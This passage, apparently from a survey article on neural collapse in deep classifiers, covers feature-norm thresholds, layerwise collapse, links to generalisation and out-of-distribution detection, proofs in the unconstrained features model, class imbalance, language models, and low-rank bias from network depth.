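| Units per layer | 128, 256, 512, 1024 | 383, 327, 310, 257 |
| Hidden layers | 2*, 3*, 5, 7 | 273, 250, 297, 340 |
| Activation function | ReLU, LeakyReLU, Tanh*, GELU* | 297, 280, 220, 260 |

Wider networks collapsed sooner. Weight decay worked best in a middle range, and at the highest value r stalled at about 0.03. Rupa also reports that networks of intermediate depth collapse fastest, but the two shallow networks had an easier target. Only the five-layer and seven-layer networks are directly comparable, and the seven-layer one collapsed more slowly. The activation results have the same problem. A fifth activation function, SiLU, levelled off near 0.05 and did not cleanly cross either cutoff.

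Her central finding concerns the average length of the feature vectors. In the baseline network on MNIST it shrank from about 27 at epoch 10 to 1.06 at collapse. For a given architecture and dataset, the length at collapse varied by less than 8% between runs, even when she changed the weight decay tenfold. She calls this value a feature-norm threshold. It differs widely between settings:

| Dataset | Fully connected network | ResNet-20 |
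|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.05 | 5.87 |
| FashionMNIST | 1.37* | 1.68 |
| CIFAR10 | 0.90* | 1.52 |

To test whether the length causes collapse, Rupa took networks at the end of the cross-entropy phase and multiplied the weights of the last hidden layer by 0.3 or 3, which changed the average feature length from 16 to 4.9 or 49. All of them collapsed, at lengths between 1.05 and 1.10, and the time of collapse did not differ significantly. This kind of training therefore returns the length to about the same value, and setting the length by hand does not make collapse happen earlier.

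Squared error explains why such a value exists. After collapse, w_c and h point the same way, so the logit of the correct class is the product of their lengths. The target for that logit is 1, and weight decay favours sharing the product equally between the two. Rupa works this out for a simplified model and gets a feature length of

√((C−1)/C · (1−λ/2)) ≈ 0.95

for ten classes, where λ is the strength of weight decay. This is close to the value for the fully connected network on MNIST and shows why weight decay barely affects it. It does not explain the 5.87 of the ResNet-20.

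Cross-entropy has no such target, because larger logits always lower the loss. In the run trained with cross-entropy alone, the feature length stayed between 11 and 25. The threshold has therefore been shown only for squared error on datasets with ten classes. Rupa's CIFAR100 runs failed to collapse under three optimiser configurations.

### Collapse across the layers

The earlier layers that produce the penultimate features also change during training. Hui and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers on 1,000 MNIST images with cross-entropy and tracked the plain variance ratio at each layer. The last hidden layer collapsed first and most, the middle layer later and less, and the first layer least. They called this cascading collapse and presented it as the result of a single preliminary experiment.

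*Simplifying Neural Networks During Training* (Sciandra, Fonio and Esposito, 2026) reports that Rangamani, Lindegaard and colleagues (2023) found geometry close to a simplex frame in several of the final layers. Fixing those layers as simplex frames after training removed many parameters and barely reduced accuracy. Rangamani and colleagues interpreted their findings to mean that a network first maps its inputs into a space where linear boundaries can separate the classes, then pulls the features of each class closer together.

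Sciandra and colleagues measured the plain ratio at every layer and epoch in fully connected networks, VGGs and ResNets on four image datasets. Compared with its value after the first epoch, the ratio tended to rise in the early layers and fall in the late ones. The boundary between these two groups of layers appeared early in training and then stayed stable.

They used the layer labels to shorten networks during training. Once every layer had kept its label for 15 epochs, they replaced the late group with a single linear layer and continued training. This removed between 35% and 94% of the parameters. Across 21 combinations of network and dataset, the accuracy of the shortened networks did not differ significantly from that of full training. The late layers therefore add little to accuracy on the original classes, which is related to the tunnel effect.

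Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto describe the early layers differently from Sciandra and colleagues. They found that NC1 fell at every layer once training had begun, and that it was lower in deeper layers. Sciandra and colleagues used the plain ratio, while Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto used the pseudo-inverse measure, which ignores spread in the residual subspace. This may explain some of the disagreement, and the difference in architectures may also contribute. Theoretical work has begun to cover the layers too, and *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) does so for networks without activation functions.

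### From training images to new images

All the measurements above describe images from the training set. Hui and colleagues found that test features do not collapse. They trained ResNets, DenseNets and VGGs with cross-entropy for 80,000 steps on five datasets of small images, without augmentation. For each network they computed the plain ratio on the test set, around the test images' own class means. They then recomputed it around the C points that best fitted the test features, regardless of the labels. The second ratio was smaller, but neither came close to zero.

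A larger training set had opposite effects on the training and test spread partly because training stopped after a finite time. With unlimited training, they expect the training spread to vanish for every size of training set, while the test spread would still depend on the size. They also warn against treating the smaller test spread as a cause of the better accuracy, since a classifier that makes fewer mistakes on new images almost has to scatter them less. Xu and Liu's results on test images suggest that the tightening may also be partial, with new images gathering along the directions that separate the classes but still scattering in the others.

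Hui and colleagues also argue that collapse onto C points, one per class, cannot guarantee accuracy. A few layers appended to any trained classifier can convert its decision into a vector with a 1 for the chosen class and 0 elsewhere. Every input, training or new, then maps to one of C points, but the decisions stay the same, so a classifier that guessed at random on new images still does. Collapse is not necessary for accuracy either, because networks trained for less than one epoch on a very large dataset do not fit their training data but can still match the test accuracy of networks that do.

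### The case for a link with accuracy

Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, defend a connection. They start from grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but becomes accurate on new ones only much later. For a linear layer without biases, they prove that

P(error) ≤ Σ_c p(c) Σ_{k≠c} 1/(1 + m_ck²/V_c).

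Here p(c) is the frequency of class c, and V_c is the within-class variance over all possible inputs of that class, including those outside the training set. The margin m_ck is the distance from the mean of class c to its boundary with class k, or zero if the mean lies on the wrong side. The features are rescaled so that the longest possible one has length 1.

The proof considers each rival class k separately. An input of class c scores at least as high for k as for c only if its feature falls at least m_ck below the class average along the direction w_c − w_k. By Cantelli's inequality, this happens with probability at most V/(V + m_ck²), where V is the variance of the class's features along that direction. Summing over the rival classes gives the bound.

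With ten classes and the same ratio m²/V for every pair, the bound on the error is below 100% only when that ratio exceeds 8. A ratio of 99 guarantees an error of at most 9%. The bound is loose because V_c includes the variance in every direction, even those that cannot affect the decision. Small variance on new inputs is therefore sufficient for high accuracy, but not necessary.

Two further results connect V_c to training. The first bounds the gap between V_c and the variance on the training set, and the bound depends on the size of the network's weights. The second shows that gradient descent with weight decay reduces the training variance, sometimes long after the network has fitted the training examples. Together they give an explanation of grokking in which accuracy on new inputs rises when the features collapse.

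### Collapse without accuracy, and accuracy without collapse

Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, separated the two experimentally. They measured collapse for each pair of classes by dividing the spread within the classes by the squared distance between their means, so a low value means tight, well-separated classes.

In their first experiment, on grokking, Han and colleagues trained a small transformer on modular addition for a million steps, using three seeds and holding out half the problems. The collapse measure began to fall while the network was only memorising, before its accuracy on the held-out problems improved. Tightly clustered training classes are therefore an unreliable sign that a network will generalise. This is compatible with Sakamoto and Sato's bound, which concerns the variance on new inputs, because Han and colleagues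 measured the training examples.

In the second experiment, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR10 and subtracted a small multiple of the collapse measure from the cross-entropy loss, so that spreading the classes out lowered the loss. After a brief drop, the measure rose throughout training, and the angles between the class means moved away from the simplex frame. Training and validation accuracy were unaffected.

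This shows that a network can generalise as well without collapse as with it, but only in a narrow setting. Validation accuracy was about 78%, which is low for CIFAR10. With data augmentation and a version of the network adapted to small images, accuracy reached 94%, but the same extra term no longer prevented collapse. Without augmentation, a term ten times stronger made training unstable, and weaker ones had little effect.

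More spread in directions that the linear layer ignores would also raise the collapse measure, without changing any prediction. The altered angles show that this cannot have been the only change, but Han and colleagues did not report how much of the added spread lay in those directions. If most of it did, the result would easily fit Sakamoto and Sato's bound.

Han and colleagues propose that flatness matters more than collapse for accuracy. A solution is flat if small changes to the weights hardly change the loss, and they use a measure of flatness that does not depend on the scale of the weights. When they pushed networks away from flat solutions on CIFAR10, validation accuracy stayed near 60%, against 78% normally, and recovered once they stopped. They had to cap the weights and normalise the features to keep training stable, so the intervention changed more than flatness. They also prove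 that a fully collapsed network becomes flat as cross-entropy training enlarges its last-layer weights. Collapse would then be one way to reach a flat solution, which could explain why it often accompanies good accuracy.

### Why the gap matters for unfamiliar inputs

Many out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors estimate the class means and within-class spread from the training set, then use these to measure how far a new input lies from each class. But the training set understates the spread of new images from familiar classes, which a detector must accept, because their features cluster less tightly than the training features.

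Suppose that, along some direction, the features of a class have a standard deviation of 0.1 on the training set and 0.3 on new images. A new image then typically lies three training standard deviations from its class mean, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs whose threshold is based on the training spread would reject many ordinary images. Accepting 95% of them requires a wider threshold, which also accepts any unfamiliar input in the larger region. A very small NC1 on the training set can therefore make the space around each class mean look emptier than it is when the classifier is in use.

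## Why cross-entropy favours collapse

Cross-entropy depends on the features only through the logits, and many arrangements of the features produce good logits. A proof of neural collapse has to explain why training should end at the collapsed arrangement. Nearly all such proofs use a simplified model that keeps the last linear layer and replaces the rest of the network with features that can be chosen freely. This model penalizes large weights and features, and the collapsed arrangement has the lowest loss among arrangements of the same size.

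### The unconstrained features model

A large network can fit almost any outputs on its training set. The unconstrained features model takes this to the extreme by letting the optimiser choose each training example's feature vector directly. The name comes from *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (2020). Fang, He and colleagues call a close variant the layer-peeled model in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021).

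Let H be the d × N matrix whose columns are the features of the N training examples, and let W be the weight matrix with rows w_c. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, study the problem

minimise (1/N) Σ_i CE(W h_i, y_i) + (λ/2)(‖W‖² + ‖H‖²).

Here CE is the cross-entropy loss, y_i is the class of example i, and ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The analysis also includes a bias and allows different penalties on W and H, but neither changes the shape of the solution.

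The penalty on H is the least realistic part, because weight decay in practice acts on the weights of every layer and never on the features. Zhu and colleagues argue that weight decay still penalises the features indirectly, because bounded inputs and small weights keep them small. Fang and colleagues reach a similar form by assuming that the features a network can produce with bounded weights fill roughly an ellipsoid. The assumption matters because they also prove that collapse does not appear in their model if the features are measured with any ℓ_q norm other than the Euclidean one.

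Zhu and colleagues prove that if all classes are the same size and d ≥ C, every global minimum of their problem satisfies NC1, NC2 and NC3 exactly. Fang and colleagues prove the same for their version, but need only d ≥ C−1. Both groups find a lower bound on the loss and work out which arrangements attain it. Working with the logits gives the same result and makes it easier to see where each assumption is used.

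### The proof

For fixed W, the objective splits into a separate problem for each example, which is to minimise (1/N) CE(Wh, y) + (λ/2)‖h‖² over h. This problem is the same for every example in a class. It has exactly one solution because cross-entropy is convex in h and the squared penalty is strongly convex, so at the optimum all examples in a class have the same feature vector, which is NC1. The argument needs the penalty on H, because without it the features could spread freely in the residual subspace. *Imbalance Trouble* (Thrampoulidis, Kini et al., 2022) gives the argument for a closely related problem.

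The next step replaces W and H with the logit matrix Z = WH, which has one column per example. The cross-entropy depends only on Z, but many pairs of W and H give the same Z, and an optimal solution must use the cheapest pair. For single numbers with wh = z, the smallest possible value of ½(w² + h²) is |z|, reached when w and h have equal size. For matrices the same holds for each singular value, which gives

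min ½(‖W‖² + ‖H‖²) = ‖Z‖_*, over all W and H with WH = Z.

The nuclear norm ‖Z‖_* is the sum of the singular values of Z. The problem becomes

minimise (1/N) Σ_i CE(z_i, y_i) + λ‖Z‖_*,

which is convex, although the original was not. The exchange is exact only if the feature space has room for the factors, meaning that d is at least the rank of the best Z. That rank turns out to be C−1, so d ≥ C−1 is enough.

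Now suppose every class has n examples, so N = Cn. Since features are identical within a class, Z reduces to a C × C matrix Z̄ whose column c holds the logits shared by the examples in class c. Renaming the classes reorders the rows and columns of Z̄ in the same way, which changes neither the cross-entropy nor the singular values. Every such reordering of an optimal Z̄ is therefore optimal, and by convexity so is the average over all reorderings. In this average, the diagonal entries are all equal, as are the off-diagonal entries.

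Adding the same number to all the logits of an example leaves the softmax unchanged, and the nuclear norm is smallest when each column sums to zero, as *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data* (2023) shows. Together these facts give

Z̄ = α(I − 11ᵀ/C),

where I is the identity matrix and 11ᵀ is the matrix of ones. With three classes and α = 3, an example of the first class has logits 2, −1 and −1. No other optimum exists, because cross-entropy is strictly convex among matrices whose columns sum to zero.

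Only the scale α is left to choose. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero shows that each wrong class gets probability λ√n at the optimum. With ten classes, 5,000 examples per class and λ = 0.0001, that is about 0.7%, which leaves 94% for the correct class and gives α ≈ 4.9. A stronger penalty lowers α, and once λ reaches 1/(C√n), about 0.0014 here, the best solution sets every weight and feature to zero.

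The last step recovers W and H from Z. The cheapest pair divides each singular value evenly between the two matrices. If Z = UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition, then

W = UΣ^{1/2}Rᵀ and H = RΣ^{1/2}Vᵀ,

where R is any d × (C−1) matrix with orthonormal columns. All C−1 nonzero singular values of Z are equal, so WWᵀ is a multiple of I − 11ᵀ/C. The rows of W then have equal length and pairwise cosine −1/(C−1), which is the simplex frame of NC2. Each feature of class c equals w_c/√n, which is NC3. The matrix R is arbitrary, so the frame can point anywhere in the feature space.

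### Can gradient descent find the minimum?

Zhu and colleagues prove that when d > C, every critical point of their model's objective (where the gradient is zero) is either a global minimum or a strict saddle. At a strict saddle, the objective curves downwards in at least one direction. Gradient descent from a random start almost surely escapes these saddles and so does not stop short of a global minimum.

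The proof assumes d > C, so some direction u satisfies Wu = 0. At a critical point, the features are also orthogonal to u. Let G be the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to Z. At a critical point that is not optimal, G has a singular value σ larger than λ, with singular vectors p and q. Adding t·puᵀ to W and −t·uqᵀ to H, for small t, changes the logits by −t²·pqᵀ. This lowers the cross-entropy by about σt² and raises the penalty by λt². Because σ > λ, the objective decreases. Zhu and colleagues conjectured that the result also holds for d = C, and *Geometric Analysis of Unconstrained Feature Models with d=K* (2024) proves this for both cross-entropy and squared error.

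Zhu and colleagues took the result to mean that collapse does not depend on the optimiser. Their ResNet-18 networks collapsed on MNIST and CIFAR10 under stochastic gradient descent, Adam and L-BFGS, which also estimates curvature. But their conclusion is too broad, because the weights did not align with the class means when Zhao and colleagues trained with AdamW. AdamW shrinks the weights in a separate step, so it does not minimise the penalised objective to which the theorem applies. The theorem also gives no time scale, so slow or partial collapse in a real network does not contradict it.

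### Training without weight decay

Without the penalties the objective has no minimum, because scaling up correct logits always lowers the loss. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse*, followed the direction of W and H as they grow. They analysed gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with tiny steps. Once the summed loss is below log 2, which guarantees that every example is classified correctly, any direction to which the flow converges satisfies the first-order optimality conditions of this problem:

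minimise ½(‖W‖² + ‖H‖²) so that the correct logit of every example leads each other logit by at least 1.

The global solutions of this problem are exactly the collapsed arrangements, but other points also satisfy the conditions. Ji and colleagues give an example with four classes and one training example each. The first two classes have weight vectors (1, −1, 0, 0) and its negative, the other two have (0, 0, 1, −1) and its negative, and each feature equals the weight vector of its class. The classes therefore form two opposite pairs on perpendicular axes. Every example is classified correctly, and its correct logit exceeds the next largest by 2. In a simplex frame with the same total squared size, this margin is 2.67 and the loss per example is 0.189, compared with 0.254 for the paired arrangement. At the paired arrangement, the gradient is parallel to W and H, so exact gradient descent would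 only scale them up and keep the same pattern.

Ji and colleagues prove that such points are unstable. Any arrangement that is not optimal has another nearby with the same total size and lower loss, and collapse has the lowest loss for a given size. They also trained a ResNet-18 without weight decay on MNIST and CIFAR10, and all their collapse measures fell. They plotted these measures against the logarithm of the logarithm of training time, which suggests that the drift is slow. Garrod and Keating (2024) prove in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias* that when the model has several free layers, arrangements like the paired one can have lower loss than collapse.

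The instability of the alternatives does not prove that the flow reaches collapse, as Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2025) point out in *Diagonalizing the Softmax*. They prove that it does in a special case, where the number of classes is a power of two and W and H start from a particular pattern of +1 and −1 entries. The softmax preserves this pattern, so training changes only the C−1 singular values of the logit matrix. If these all start above zero, the ratios between them converge to 1, which is collapse.

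The path to collapse can be long and indirect. With eight or more classes, the flow from some starting points first moves away from collapse, as measured by the usual squared distance, and it can linger near a lower-rank arrangement because it slows exponentially as the logits grow. Garrod and colleagues explain that experiments seldom show this because small random starting weights push the logits towards the simplex shape early in training, before the slow regime begins.

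### Classes of unequal size

If some classes have more examples than others, swapping a large class with a small one changes the loss, so the relabelling argument fails. The argument for NC1 does not depend on class sizes, so the features of each class should still gather at a point.

Fang and colleagues solved their model numerically for two groups of classes, large and small, and varied the ratio R between the class sizes. As R grew, the weight vectors of the small classes turned towards one another, and above a finite threshold they became identical. Fang and colleagues call this minority collapse. They proved that the vectors merge as R goes to infinity, but their evidence for an exact merger at a finite R is numerical. A network in minority collapse gives all the small classes the same probability for every input, so it cannot fit its training set.

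The convex form of Zhu and colleagues' penalised problem gives a threshold for when classes merge. If merged classes have m examples each, separating them lowers the cross-entropy by √m/N per unit of nuclear norm but raises the penalty by λ per unit. The classes therefore merge when √m/N ≤ λ. With five classes of 5,000 examples, five small ones and λ = 0.0001, the small classes merge if they have six or fewer examples each. The five merged classes behave like one, so the logits then have rank at most five, down from nine.

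Fang and colleagues then tested for the effect in real networks by training VGG and ResNet on FashionMNIST and CIFAR10, keeping all the images of three, five or seven classes and a small sample of the rest. The weight vectors of the small classes merged once R was large enough, and for VGG-13 on CIFAR10 this happened close to the ratio that the model predicted. In another experiment, they kept the small classes fixed at five or six images each and enlarged only the others, and test accuracy on the small classes got worse at R = 1000.

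Thrampoulidis and colleagues studied the case where λ goes to zero, so that the network fits every example. The logits then keep the balanced pattern whatever the class sizes, with 1 − 1/C for the correct class and −1/C for the others, up to a common scale. The singular values of Z are no longer equal, however, and dividing them between W and H distorts the geometry. Their formulas give the following for ten classes, half of them a hundred times larger than the rest:

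| | Balanced classes | Large classes | Small classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle between weight vectors in the group | 96° | 99° | 70° |
| Length of weight vectors, relative to the small classes | 1 | 2.4 | 1 |
| Length of features, relative to the small classes | 1 | 0.34 | 1 |

The weights no longer line up with the class means, so both NC2 and NC3 fail, although the logits still have rank C−1. In ResNet-18 networks trained on unbalanced versions of CIFAR10, MNIST and FashionMNIST, the features and weights approached this geometry faster than they approached the simplex frame, but the fit got worse as the imbalance grew. Thrampoulidis and colleagues explain this partly by the solution's dependence on λ. No positive λ gives exactly the limiting geometry when the classes are unequal, whereas λ affects only the scale when they are equal.

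### More classes than dimensions

When d is smaller than C−1, the best logit matrix has a higher rank than any product WH can have, so the nuclear-norm problem no longer describes what the network can do. Gao and colleagues prove, under conditions on the training parameters, that the features of each class still gather at a single point and align with the weights. As the bound on the vector lengths goes to infinity, the weight vectors approach the Grassmannian frame, in which the closest two vectors are as far apart as possible.

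When the vectors are long, the logits are large and the closest rival class dominates each example's loss. Reducing the loss therefore means moving the closest pair of classes apart. Four classes in a plane go to the corners of a square. The angles between them are no longer all equal, since neighbours are 90 degrees apart and opposite corners are 180 degrees apart. The features fill all d dimensions, leaving no residual subspace.

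### Language models

A language model is also a classifier trained with cross-entropy. Its classes are the around a hundred thousand possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), and its penultimate features represent the preceding text, or context. It usually has far fewer feature dimensions than tokens, and some tokens are far more common than others. The labels are also ambiguous, because the same context can have many continuations.

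In *Linguistic Collapse* (2024), Wu and Papyan measured the collapse properties in hundreds of language models. Collapse was stronger in larger models and with longer training, and it correlated with better performance on new text even among models of the same size. The models were small by current standards and, according to *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024), trained for a few epochs on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories.

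The same paper argues that mapping all the contexts of one next token to a single point does not minimise the training loss. This follows from the argument for NC1, because the best feature for a context, with W fixed, depends on the whole distribution of its continuations. Two contexts should therefore share a feature vector if they have the same distribution, not merely because they happened to precede the same word. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) adds that the singular vectors of a matrix recording which tokens follow which contexts determine the geometry of both the token and context representations, and that these vectors correspond to recognisable concepts.

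Du, He and Su (2026), in *Uncovering Symmetry Transfer in Large Language Models via Layer-Peeled Optimization*, extend the relabelling argument to ambiguous labels. For a model restricted to a small set of related tokens, they prove that the best logits share any symmetry of the next-token distributions. If the tokens are fully interchangeable, like colours in answers to "what is your favorite color?", their weight vectors form a simplex frame. Days of the week are interchangeable only under shifts, since a sentence about deadlines keeps its pattern when every day moves forward by one. The angle between two days' weight vectors should then depend only on how many days apart they are.

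Du and colleagues found approximately these patterns in openly available models, including Mistral-7B. This suggests that the simplex frame in image classifiers reflects the symmetry of the labels, where every class is equally frequent and equally different from every other. But the result covers only selected groups of tokens, not the geometry of a whole vocabulary.

### Proofs for whole networks

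The unconstrained features model assumes that the lower layers can map each training example to any feature vector. Newer proofs replace this assumption with conditions on a real network. *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (2024), by Jacot and co-authors, covers networks with a wide first layer and at least two linear layers at the end, trained by gradient descent with weight decay.

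The argument needs the extra linear layer because weight decay balances neighbouring linear layers, so that the output directions of one match the input directions of the next. The features entering the last layer then have almost no component that the layer discards, and they can differ within a class only if the outputs differ. Low training error makes the outputs nearly equal, which gives NC1. If the features entering the linear part are also not stretched too unevenly, the class means are perpendicular and align with the weights. Jacot and co-authors prove this further condition for solutions that are nearly optimal or that remain stable under a large learning rate. Subtracting the average from perpendicular means of equal length gives a simplex frame.

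Ordinary image classifiers end in a single linear layer, so the theorem does not cover them directly. According to *CÆNL* (2026), a paper on choosing training data, Súkeník and co-authors have since proved that the global optima of certain regularised ResNets and transformers are approximately collapsed, and that the approximation improves with depth. This result does not establish whether training reaches those optima.

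### Inputs outside the training set

In the unconstrained features model, H has one column per training example. *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* acknowledges that the model "has no hope of generalizing to a test set". The model has no function from images to features, so it does not predict the features of a new input, whether or not that input belongs to one of the training classes.

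Zhu and colleagues trained networks on images with random labels, and the networks still collapsed. Such a network has the same training geometry as one trained on the correct labels, but it labels new images no better than chance because its classes mean nothing.

Even with correct labels, solutions that are equivalent in the model can differ on new images. The optimal frame may have any orientation, and any class may take any of its vectors. Gao and colleagues trained networks that fitted the training set equally well but reached the frame in different orientations, or with the classes assigned to its vectors in a different order, and found that their test performance differed widely. Hong and Ling reach a compatible result for shallow networks, using an analysis that explicitly includes the training data. As *CÆNL* summarises it, collapse can coexist with poor generalisation when the signal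 in the data is weak. Where the features of an unfamiliar input lie therefore depends on layers that the model leaves out, so researchers have to measure this in trained networks.

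## How depth and softmax temperature can push the rank below C−1

The proof that cross-entropy leads to features of C−1 dimensions assumes a single weight matrix between the free features and the logits. With several matrices in a row, weight decay penalizes each extra direction more, so arrangements of lower rank can have a lower loss than the simplex frame. Trained networks can also lose rank at ordinary weight decay when their logits start out small or the softmax temperature is high.

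### What extra layers do to the penalty

Suppose L weight matrices follow the free features, so that Z = W_L ⋯ W_1 H. The single-layer model is the case L = 1. Weight decay penalises all L+1 factors. Each singular value s of Z is then a product of L+1 numbers, one from each factor, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal to s^{1/(L+1)}. The cheapest way to produce Z therefore costs

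min ½(‖W_L‖² + … + ‖W_1‖² + ‖H‖²) = ((L+1)/2) · Σ s_i^{2/(L+1)}.

The sum on the right is a power of a Schatten quasi-norm of Z. For L = 1 it is the nuclear norm from the single-layer proof. As L grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and every nonzero term tends to 1, so the sum approaches the number of nonzero singular values, which is the rank.

For L = 1, one singular value of 8 and two singular values of 4 have the same penalty, 8. For L = 2, the penalty is 6 for the single value and 7.6 for the pair. For L = 5, it is 6 for the single value and 9.5 for the pair. Greater depth therefore favours putting the same total into fewer directions, a tendency researchers call low-rank bias.

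### Arrangements that beat the simplex frame

Garrod and Keating compare neural collapse with an arrangement of classes in pairs, the same one that appeared earlier as an unstable alternative in the single-layer model. For an even number of classes, the logit matrix consists of 2 × 2 blocks along the diagonal,

[ 1 −1 ; −1 1 ],

with zeros everywhere else. An example's correct logit is α, its partner class gets −α, and all other classes get 0. The matrix has rank C/2.

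At the same scale α, the correct logit in a simplex frame leads every rival by α. In the paired arrangement it leads the partner by 2α and the others by α, so the cross-entropy is slightly lower. The paired arrangement has C/2 singular values, each twice as large as the C−1 singular values of the simplex frame. Its penalty is therefore lower when

(C/2) · 2^{2/(L+1)} < C−1.

This holds for C ≥ 4 when L ≥ 3, and for C ≥ 6 when L = 2. In those cases, neural collapse cannot be the global minimum at any strength of weight decay. Garrod and Keating cover odd C with a small modification.

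The rank can be even lower, as an example with ten classes in two dimensions shows. If ten unit vectors are spaced 36 degrees apart on a circle and each class uses one as both its weight vector and its feature, the correct logit is 1 and the nearest rival is cos 36° = 0.81, a gap of 0.19. In a simplex frame of unit vectors, the gap is 1 + 1/9 = 1.11. The circle still classifies every training example correctly, but it needs logits about 5.8 times as large to reach the same margin.

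With more layers, each factor has to grow less to produce that extra scale. In a single-layer model, the weights and the features would each have to grow 2.4-fold, while with L = 5, each of the six factors has to grow by only 34%. The table gives the sum Σ s_i^{2/(L+1)} for ten classes, with each arrangement scaled so that the correct logit exceeds the largest incorrect logit by 1.

| L | Simplex frame (rank 9) | Five pairs (rank 5) | Circle (rank 2) |
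|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 52.4 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 7.9 | 17.6 |
| 3 | 9.0 | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| 5 | 9.0 | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 5.7 | 3.6 |

Of the three arrangements, the simplex frame has the lowest penalty only at L = 1. The pairs have the lowest at L = 2 and L = 3, and the circle has the lowest at L = 5. Other arrangements of intermediate rank may have even lower penalties.

Garrod and Keating prove more generally that, for any arrangement whose rank exceeds the minimum needed to classify the training set, a lower-rank arrangement has lower loss once L is large enough. That minimum is at most two for any number of classes, because the classes can be arranged on a circle. If weight decay shrinks faster than 1/L, all but at most two singular values of the best logit matrix become exponentially small in L relative to the matrix's overall size. If weight decay shrinks more slowly than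 1/L, the penalty dominates the cross-entropy and the best logits shrink to zero.

### Nonlinear layers and real networks

Before the work on the linear model, Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024) studied ReLU layers in *Neural Collapse versus Low-Rank Bias*. They used squared error without bias terms, for which complete collapse gives perpendicular class means and rank C. They proved that collapse is not optimal when L ≥ 4 and C ≥ 6, or when L = 3 and C ≥ 10.

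The counterexample uses a graph, and ten classes are enough to show how it works. Each class is assigned a different one of the ten possible pairs of five items. In the intermediate layers, the feature of a class has equal positive entries for its two items and zeros for the other three, so all ten classes fit in five dimensions.

The last hidden layer has to recover ten separate directions, and the ReLU makes this possible. Each unit corresponds to one pair of items. It adds 1 for each of the class's two items outside that pair and subtracts 1 for each item inside it, which gives 2, 0 or −2. The ReLU replaces −2 with 0, which raises the rank from five to ten. For large C, the rank of the intermediate layers grows only like the square root of C.

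Súkeník and colleagues prove that the last-layer features of each class still coincide at every optimum of their model. The low-rank bias therefore affects the arrangement of the class means (NC2) but not within-class collapse (NC1), as one would expect, since spread within classes could only add directions.

Gradient descent found such solutions. In ten runs with L = 4 and ten classes, the intermediate layers had ranks between 5 and 8, and the loss was lower than that of the best collapsed solution. In a few runs, the angles between class means matched the graph construction exactly. Súkeník and colleagues then attached a small fully connected network to a ResNet-20 and trained it on real images with ordinary weight decay on all parameters. With five attached layers, the class means in the third layer had rank 8 or 9 on CIFAR10 and between 5 and 7 on MNIST.

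Those runs used weight decay of 0.08 on CIFAR10 and 0.04 on MNIST, whereas ordinary training of such networks uses 0.0001 to 0.0005. On CIFAR10, weaker weight decay did not reduce the rank. The results show that training can reach low-rank solutions in real networks, but they are not evidence that typical classifiers have them.

Garrod and Keating ran similar experiments with cross-entropy. They attached three linear layers to a ResNet-20 and put a penalty on those layers and on the features entering them. The output had four singular values above 10⁻⁶ on MNIST and three on CIFAR10, whereas complete collapse would give nine. They also extended their theorem to ReLU layers, for at least ten classes and five layers, under a technical assumption about how the ReLU affects the global mean. That assumption held in their experiments.

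### Why collapse still appears

If collapse is not optimal in deep models, something else must explain why it is so common in practice. Garrod and Keating show that collapsed solutions remain critical points when weight decay is weak, and that the loss does not curve downwards in any direction around them (the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, has no negative eigenvalues). Gradient descent that reaches such a point therefore cannot easily escape. In the single-layer model, by contrast, every critical point that is not a global minimum has a direction in which the loss curves downwards.

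In wide networks, collapsed solutions also occupy more of the parameter space than lower-rank solutions. Many settings of the weight matrices produce the same logits, and Garrod and Keating calculate the dimension of the set of such settings for each arrangement. The ratio of this dimension for collapse to the dimension for a solution of rank r increases with the width d, from below 1 towards (C−1)/r. This limit is 1.8 for ten classes arranged in five pairs.

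Their experiments with L = 2 and ten classes fit this account. Collapse was unlikely in narrow models and became more likely with greater width or weaker weight decay. Súkeník and colleagues saw the same effect of width with squared error, so a wider model could end with a higher loss. But gradient descent does not necessarily reach a higher-dimensional set of solutions from a larger region of starting points. Garrod and Keating call their explanation heuristic, and they still observed low-rank solutions at widths where the ratio was above 1.

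Low-rank solutions also have only a tiny advantage when weight decay is weak, because as weight decay approaches zero, so does the loss of every arrangement that classifies the training set correctly.

### Depth without weight decay

The bias does not require weight decay. Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, removed it from the deep linear model and followed gradient flow on cross-entropy. As in the single-layer case, the weights grow without limit, so the relevant comparison is the margin each arrangement achieves for a given total weight norm. At the same values of C and L as before, another arrangement achieves a larger margin than collapse, although collapse remains a local optimum.

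Their explanation is that low-rank factors lose less norm when multiplied. If L+1 aligned factors each have norm 1 and r equal singular values, each singular value is 1/√r and the product has norm r^{−L/2}, which is larger for smaller r. For ten classes and L = 3, five pairs give logits 2.4 times as large as the simplex frame does. The simplex frame gets about 1.5 times more margin from logits of a given size, which is not enough to compensate.

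As L goes to infinity, the best arrangement is the circle, provided that each class sits at one point, all features have the same length and the logit matrix is positive semidefinite. In the experiments, every deep model that converged to rank 2 had its classes evenly spaced on a circle. At intermediate ranks r, the margins matched those of single-layer models with only r feature dimensions, even when the deep models' layers were wide enough for the simplex frame.

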